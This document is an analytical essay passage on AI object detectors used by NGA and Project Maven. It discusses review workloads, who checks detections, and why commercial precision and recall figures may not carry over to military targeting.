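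By May 2025 NGA had accredited two models, one from NGA Maven, its programme for finding military targets in images, and one developed by another intelligence organization. A year later, SpaceNews' *NGA pushes AI adoption as demand grows for always-on intelligence* reported that NGA was inviting companies to submit their models for a 90-day accreditation process. Accreditation could give companies an advantage in competing for contracts, which suggests that it was not yet compulsory.

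Ninety days is a long time for software that changes often. Preligens has a six-week release cycle, so a model it submitted on the first day would be two releases old by the end. NGA may have a quick procedure for updates, and Whitworth promised to make the process "swift and repeatable". Without a quick procedure, a vendor would have to choose whether to deliver the accredited model or its latest one.

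### How fast the detections have to arrive

BlackSky says it typically delivers images and analysis within 90 minutes of taking the picture, and it aims for 60 with its newest satellites. This is a general claim about its service, not a published term of its NGA orders. The 90 minutes include sending the image to the ground and processing it, so a reviewer would have only part of that time. BlackSky lists the "elimination of manual analysis delays" among the benefits to customers, and having a person check detections before delivery would add such a delay.

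One way around the problem is to deliver an automated file first and a reviewed one later, an option Ursa Space offers its ship customers. This would work for Ursa's oil order for NGA because storage tanks stay in place, but it would work much less well for alerts about moving objects. NGA did not say in its announcement whether either order includes a reviewed version.

Planet wants to cut the delay further by running the detector on the satellite. In March 2026, its Pelican-4 satellite found aircraft at Alice Springs "just a few minutes after imagery capture", according to Planet. The company eventually aims to detect objects, work out their map positions and write the finished file in orbit, then send it to customers through links between satellites. Its chief executive, Will Marshall, spoke of reducing the wait for answers "from hours to minutes".

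Planet expects this to save transmission time and cost. The saving is greatest if the satellite sends the list of detections first and the image later, or never. Without the image, nobody could check the list by eye, however much time they had. Planet hasn't said that it will withhold images. Doing so would hardly matter for a test at one airport, but it would matter a great deal for a warning that a customer intended to act on within minutes.

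### How many reviewers it would take

The area that BlackSky monitors for NGA is a poor measure of the checking work, partly because the company hasn't said how often it searches that area. Searching it every day would produce about 30 times as many detections to check as searching it once a month. The reported area has also changed. BlackSky reported more than 30 million square kilometres in September 2025 and more than 14 million, nearly a tenth of the Earth's land, in March 2026. It explained neither figure, so the area may have shrunk or BlackSky may have counted it differently.

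The number of detections is a better starting point. No firm publishes this number for its NGA orders, so this example is illustrative. Vantor's monitoring service can watch hundreds of sites at once, according to Oxford. If a firm photographs 300 sites once a day and finds an average of 200 objects per image, it delivers 60,000 detections a day.

| Time per check | Hours of checking per day | Reviewers needed, on eight-hour shifts | Yearly cost at $50 an hour |
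|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 seconds | 20 | 3 | $0.4 million |
| 5 seconds | 83 | 11 | $1.5 million |
| 10 seconds | 167 | 21 | $3.0 million |

The fastest rate comes from the search for missile sites and the slowest from the project on birds in weather radar. The rate for vehicles and small aircraft is probably between the two. Reviewers would also need breaks and days off, so the actual number of staff would be larger.

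BlackSky's facility order is worth at most $6.1 million a year on average. Reviewing every detection in this example would cost a quarter of that at five seconds per check, and half at ten seconds. A firm could afford this only if NGA paid for it, and competitors would offer a lower price by leaving out the review.

The total number of detections is a bigger obstacle than the deadline. At five seconds per detection, one reviewer could check an image with 200 detections in 17 minutes, which might well fit into BlackSky's 90 minutes. A busy port with 2,000 vehicles and ships would take one person nearly three hours, or six people about half an hour. A firm could therefore promise a quick check of a few important airfields, even if it couldn't do so everywhere.

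It could also check only the sites where something seems to have changed. If the count of aircraft or vehicles changed unusually at 10 of the 300 sites, a reviewer could go through all the detections at those 10 in under three hours. This would catch many false alarms. But if four bombers arrived at an airfield and the software missed all of them, the count would stay the same and nobody would check the images of that airfield.

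A small sample is enough to measure accuracy. Checking 300 random detections a day at ten seconds each takes 50 minutes. If the reviewer judged them correctly and found that 89 percent were real, the precision of that day's whole output would probably be within about 4 percentage points of that. NGA could ask for such a sample in every contract at little cost, and perhaps it already does.

### Who makes the final check

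As far as the public documents show, the final check falls to the government. NGA said that Luno A's results would "integrate directly into analytic workflows for operational use". Jared Newton, a technical executive at the agency, said of the earlier contract that "analysts get direct access to the information that matters". Neither statement mentions anyone confirming the detections before they reach analysts.

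NGA's analysts can't be confirming every detection either. Whitworth said the agency receives "millions of detects" a day. That figure apparently covers all its sources, and the Luno vendors' share is unknown. Checking one million at five seconds each would take about 174 people a full working day. Whitworth said NGA was using AI to help sift through the detections. SpaceNews also reported that analysts were relying on software to find objects so they could concentrate on interpretation.

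Most likely, an analyst looks closely at a detection when it will matter in a report, and the rest go unchecked into counts and trends. That close look could be very good, because NGA's analysts have classified sources that no vendor can use, and the agency runs an online service that supplies commercial images to more than 400,000 users. An analyst who doubted a vendor's detection might find a sharper picture of the same place. However, an analyst would look this closely for a ship the vendor had missed only if some other source pointed to it.

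Some users work outside NGA. Planet's maritime order serves the combatant commands, the headquarters that direct US forces in each region, and unclassified files can also go to allied governments. A duty officer who receives a list of "dark" ships may not have the image or any training in reading one. The officer might assume that an NGA analyst has checked the list, while the analyst might assume that Planet has.

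## How well do commercial figures stand in for military error rates?

In summer 2020, software scanning satellite images for targets marked a decommissioned tank. Soldiers at Fort Liberty in North Carolina checked the images and confirmed the detection, and the system sent a message to a rocket launcher, according to OODA Loop's *AI Warfare Becomes Real for US Military With Project Maven* (2024). The Pentagon started Project Maven in 2017 to find objects in drone video, and every US combatant command now uses its targeting platform.

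Outsiders can't easily learn how often soldiers in this workflow confirm a tank that isn't there, or how many tanks the software never marks, so commercial figures are the obvious substitute. Maven's budget is secret, and reporters can't get its records under the Freedom of Information Act, according to Kraus's *How the U.S. Military Learned to Embrace AI Warfare* (2026).

### The case for using them

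Some military detections come from the same companies. Vantor, for example, sells detections to the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency (NGA), according to Taylor's (2025) *AI-powered object detection technology to be provided to NGA by Maxar*. The military also searches commercial images itself, as soldiers and marines did in a late-2020 exercise called Scarlet Dragon, according to Army Times' *This system may allow small Army teams to probe 1,000 targets*.

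The detectors are probably similar too. The NGA helped to create xView, and the US Army's research laboratory funds studies of Faster R-CNN and YOLO, two families of detector that anyone can download. A classified detector may use another design, but it would still need labelled images to learn from and a threshold.

Outsiders may also overestimate what the secrecy hides, since it's possible that nobody has measured the military error rate that the commercial figures stand in for. The Republic of Agora (2025) carried a paper arguing that the Defense Department doesn't appear to be developing the tools to assess the accuracy of military AI systematically. The Department of Defense's *TE of AIES Guidebook* (2025), a manual for testing systems that contain AI, warns that rapid changes to these systems make it hard to generalize from particular tests. The NGA does evaluate models for accreditation,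 though, so the paper's charge may be too broad.

### The military figures that are public

Accounts of Maven's earliest results seem to contradict each other. Trajectory Magazine's *Operationalizing Project Maven* repeats a report that the software identified people, vehicles and types of building with about 80 percent accuracy a week after combat trials began. But Kraus, reviewing Katrina Manson's 2026 book *Project Maven*, writes that the early detections in Somalia were wrong more than half the time.

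Both statements could be true. If the drone video showed 100 objects, and the software found 80 of them but also reported 100 that weren't there, its recall was 0.80 and its precision 0.44. Weisgerber reports in *The US Military's AI Can't Find Targets On Its Own — Yet* that General Mike Holmes of the US Air Force still considered such software less reliable than teams of people nearly two years after the Pentagon began using it.

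In December 2021, Major General Daniel Simpson described a worse failure, in an experimental Air Force target-recognition program that had performed well in perfect conditions, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine (2021). According to flyingpenguin's *Subtle Tweak to AI Blows Up Missile Accuracy Test*, a blog post that quotes the original story, the program first had to find one surface-to-surface missile using a sensor that viewed the scene at a slant. It then had to find several missiles using a second sensor that viewed them from almost directly above, and it was right only about 25 percent of the time. Because the sensor, the angle and the number of missiles all changed together, the test can't show which change made the program less accurate.

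The program was nevertheless 90 percent confident in its answers, Simpson said in Defense One's *This Air Force Targeting AI Thought It Had a 90% Success Rate*. He blamed the training data. If an organization had sent its analysts only the detections the program was unsure of, they would have seen few of these mistakes.

In 2024 Bloomberg reported that soldiers correctly identified a tank 84 percent of the time and the Maven software about 60 percent, falling to 30 percent in snow, according to the summary in The Kyiv Independent's *NYT Project Maven AI having mixed results on Ukraine's battlefields*. *Maven, a system that analyzes satellite data to identify targets* gives the same 84 and 60 percent, but for objects in general. The percentages could mean that soldiers found 84 of 100 tanks in wide images, or that they correctly named 84 of 100 objects they were shown.

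If the test was a search, soldiers who checked only what the software marked could have confirmed at most 60 of 100 tanks, while soldiers who searched the images themselves would have found 84. In snow, checking only the marked objects could have confirmed at most 30. The software saves a lot of time, though, and a commander who has to search a whole front may accept finding fewer tanks in order to find them sooner.

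*Point, click, destroy* (2026), another review of Manson's book, gives newer figures. Models with a 70 percent success rate in Afghanistan fell to 30 percent in the Philippines, where people walked in front of green jungle instead of dusty yellow ground. These models presumably searched drone video, because a person is too small to recognize in most satellite images.

The same review reports that Maven was still producing ten incorrect detections per square kilometre long after it reached Ukraine. If each square kilometre also held one real vehicle, and the software had a 60 percent chance of finding it, only about 6 percent of the detections would be real. A search of 100 square kilometres would produce 1,000 false detections, which would take 83 minutes to check at five seconds each.

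A detector doesn't have to be unusually poor to produce a result that bad. Cannaday and colleagues calculated that, for missile sites, a detector that correctly judges about 99 percent of small image squares would still make nearly nine errors per square kilometre.

These figures come from a journalist's reporting and officers' remarks, without the test images or scoring rules, so outsiders cannot check them. They are still better evidence about Maven than Planet's precision figure for ships.

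### How far accuracy falls in a new place

Academic researchers can test a detector in a new place while keeping other conditions the same. In *Adapting Vehicle Detectors for Aerial Imagery to Unseen Domains with Weak Supervision*, Fang, Jeon and colleagues (2025) trained four car detectors on aerial photographs of Selwyn, New Zealand, and tested them on photographs of Utah. Both sets had 12.5-centimetre pixels, so coarser images can't explain the results. But the New Zealand cars were mostly on orderly streets, while many of the Utah vehicles were off the road on sand and rock.

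The researchers also tried training on DOTA, a public collection of aerial images. The table gives average precision on the Utah images:

| Detector | Trained on New Zealand | Trained on DOTA | Trained on New Zealand, then adapted to Utah |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faster R-CNN | 53.1% | 52.5% | 69.3% |
| YOLOv5 | 63.2% | 57.6% | 68.8% |
| YOLOv8 | 62.9% | 71.4% | 75.4% |
| ViTDet | 55.7% | 50.4% | 72.0% |

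Detectors trained in Utah scored "at least 25.7% higher" there than those trained in New Zealand. Whether this means a relative difference or percentage points, the detectors trained in New Zealand scored at least a fifth lower. The size of the drop also depended on the detector. DOTA was the better training set for YOLOv8 and the worse one for YOLOv5, so a buyer can't subtract a standard amount from a published score to account for a new country.

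The last column shows how much of the loss the researchers could recover with little labelling. They labelled the Utah training images only as containing a car or not, and used an image generator to make artificial Utah scenes with the cars already marked. This improved all four detectors. Some older methods that use no Utah labels lowered scores, and one cut Faster R-CNN's score from 53.1 percent to 29.0 percent.

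In *Diagnosing Aerial-View Object Detectors with Foundational Image Generative Models*, Panev, Jeon and colleagues (2026) studied which surroundings detectors struggle with. They generated 5,453 artificial aerial images of places such as cities, deserts and forests, then tested three detectors, each trained separately on three datasets. Cities were a weak spot for all nine combinations, industrial areas for seven, and deserts for only two. The weakness in cities is a concern for military users because mistakes there are especially likely to harm civilians.

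Adding a few thousand real photographs of the kinds of places where a detector did poorly usually helped. One detector trained on Utah rose from 81.6 to 95.0 percent, but one trained on DOTA rose only from 93.8 to 94.7 percent. The researchers measured these gains on the artificial images, so the improvement over a real city could be smaller.

Something similar happened in the Ukraine war. Maven's early models weren't adapted to the country, to snow or to tanks, as Manson explains in Bateman and Manson (2026), *Inside the Pentagon's AI War Machine*. The team gathered more satellite images and had companies retrain the models overnight. A military error rate from the first week of a war may therefore be out of date within a month, and it may rise again when the season changes.

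Panev and colleagues also reported how often a person confirmed machine detections. Two general-purpose AI models drew boxes around vehicles in real aerial photographs, and a person accepted or rejected each box. The person accepted 65 percent of the boxes in Miami, 48 percent in an industrial part of Los Angeles and 69 percent in the desert around Phoenix. Military detectors should do better than these models, which weren't built for aerial images. But the acceptance rate differed by about 20 percentage points between places in one country, even with the same software and pixel size.

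Some apparent losses in performance come from differences in labelling. *Generalization Under Scrutiny* (2026), a survey of research on moving detectors to new conditions, lists differences in labelling rules alongside changes in appearance and surroundings. If one organization labels a burnt-out truck as a vehicle and another doesn't, a detector's score will change between their datasets even if it performs equally well on both.

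Fang and colleagues' result suggests that a detector may lose at least a fifth of its score in a new region. Maven lost half of its score in snow, and the models that moved from Afghanistan to the Philippines lost 57 percent. Losses of this size would reduce a commercial score of 80 percent to between 34 and 64 percent. This range mixes different measures and can't predict a particular result, but it is a reason not to assume that a good score will hold in a new theatre of war.

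### Other differences between the two kinds of work

Military users also differ from the firms' customers in what they look for, what images they have and how they check. The table gives the likely effect of each difference on military errors, compared with a commercial figure:

| Difference | False detections | Missed objects |
|---|---|---|
| Decoys and concealment | More | More |
| Finer target classes | More | More |
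| Rare targets | A larger share of the list | More, if reviewers' attention drifts |
| Sharper classified images | Fewer, after retraining | Fewer, after retraining |
| Full-motion video | Unknown | Unknown |
| Trained analysts | Fewer | Fewer, if they search whole images |
| Other intelligence sources | Fewer | Fewer, if they show where to look |
| Time pressure | More | More |
| Different thresholds | Unknown | Unknown |

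**Decoys and concealment.** Armies hide their vehicles under nets and trees and set out fakes for their opponents to find. The target in the Scarlet Dragon exercise was an inflatable tank standing in the open, according to Army Times. Finding it was a success in the exercise, but in a war the same detection would be a false positive, and a soldier checking the image might well confirm it. The commercial tests had no opponent trying to fool the software, so they can't show how much decoys and concealment affect error rates.

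**Finer target classes.** An analyst choosing targets may need to know whether a tank still works. Maven's models struggled with Russian tanks that had lost their turrets, according to *Point, click, destroy*. Capella Space's results varied across aircraft types, which also suggests that accuracy for one class doesn't reliably predict accuracy for another.

Some military tasks need less detail. Manson told Bateman that planners expect to tolerate more errors in a war at sea. If commercial ships had time to leave an area, the planners might treat everything still there as hostile, even if the software couldn't identify the ships. That would make the software's task easier, but a fishing boat that stayed behind would be in great danger.

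A search for a few missile launchers in a large country produces mostly false detections, for the same reason as a search for a few ships in a large sea. But the military sometimes knows where to look. Maven's team retrained its models on the long line of tanks heading for Kyiv, where real targets were plentiful. Precision measured on that road would greatly overstate the precision of a search of the surrounding forests.

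Intelligence agencies may have classified images sharper than any firm sells, and these should reduce both kinds of error. But a detector trained on commercial images may at first perform worse on images from a different camera. *First On-Orbit Demonstration of a Geospatial Foundation Model* (2025) describes an AI model trained on other satellites' images and then run on images from the Kanyini satellite. The model's performance fell substantially, most of all at detecting clouds. An agency with plenty of labelled classified images could prevent much of this loss by retraining the detector on them.

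In Hendrix (2026), *Project Maven and the Age of AI Warfare*, Manson explains that Maven's first models analyzed each frame of drone video separately, so their marks flickered on and off. Analysts found this distracting and soon stopped using the software. The software later detected a person hiding in bushes whom no analyst had seen.

Video gives the software many chances to find an object or make a mistake. If it had a 30 percent chance of detecting a person in each frame, and the frames were independent, it would have a 97 percent chance of detecting the person at least once in ten frames. A rock with a 1 percent chance of being mistaken for a person in each frame would have about a 10 percent chance of causing a false detection over the same ten frames. Consecutive frames look much alike, so the real effect is weaker, but an error rate for single frames still can't be compared with one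 for satellite images.

Trained analysts should reject more false detections than a commercial service that delivers its output unchecked. They can also use intelligence beyond the image itself. Maven's platform combines sensor and intelligence feeds in a single display, according to ExecutiveGov's *Cameron Stanley*, and Manson puts the number at about 179.

A second source can help more than a second look at the same image. In the Ukraine example, only 6 percent of the detections are real. If analysts intercept radio signals near half of the real vehicles but near only 1 in 100 false detections, about 75 percent of the detections with a signal are real. But if they require a signal to confirm a detection, they lose half of the real vehicles the software found. The benefit also shrinks if the signal was the reason for searching that place, because it then appears to support every false detection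 nearby.

GZERO Media (2026) reports that the number of targets Maven can process in a day has risen from about 1,000 to 5,000, and that Manson thinks the ability to cross-check them is eroding. One officer described confirming detections in quick succession: "Accept. Accept. Accept." Still, 5,000 targets a day doesn't rule out careful review. At ten minutes each, checking them would take about 104 people on eight-hour shifts. The US military has that many staff, but they may not have ten minutes to check a target that is about to move, such as a missile launcher.

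The military may use a different detection threshold from commercial firms, setting it low to avoid missing a launcher or high to reduce its analysts' workload. Ten false detections per square kilometre could come from a poor detector or from a deliberate decision to keep weak candidates. Readers can't tell which without knowing the threshold and the recall.

### What carries over

Neither soldiers nor a satellite firm's reviewers can recover an object the software never marked if they check only its detections. Military detectors, like commercial ones, work on pixels, so their accuracy must also depend on an object's size, its surroundings and the detection threshold.

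Commercial error rates don't apply directly to military detection. Planet's precision of 0.89 is for ships over 25 metres in open water, and the test didn't measure how often a soldier would confirm a false tank in a Ukrainian wood. Military error rates could be higher or lower, because the military has harder targets but also better ways to check them.

An outsider can still use public figures to test an official claim. For example, a spokesperson might say that forces find 95 percent of enemy tanks because analysts confirm every detection. Confirming detections can't find tanks the software missed, so either the software finds at least 95 percent by itself or people find tanks in some other way. If the best public figure for the software is 60 percent, the spokesperson should explain which of these is true.

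A claim about precision is harder to test. Suppose the spokesperson says instead that 99 percent of confirmed vehicles are real, in an area with the 6 percent precision of the Ukraine example. For that to be true, a reviewer who accepts 95 percent of the real vehicles could wrongly accept only about one in 1,700 false detections. The missile-site reviewers had a lower error rate, with three mistakes in more than 12,000, so the claim isn't impossible. But missile sites are distinctive, and people disagree even about how many cars are in a car park. To reach 99 percent with vehicles, the military would need unusually good images, a second source or a much cleaner list.

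A military that had any of these could show that an implausible claim was true, perhaps to a committee with access to classified results. The open figures can't show whether the claim is true, but the committee can use them to ask a specific question.

Readers can also use commercial figures to spot mistakes by the military's critics. A 60 percent success rate for Maven doesn't mean that 40 percent of strikes hit the wrong object. Some of the failures may be tanks that the software missed and nobody fired at, and analysts may reject many of its false detections before anyone acts on them.
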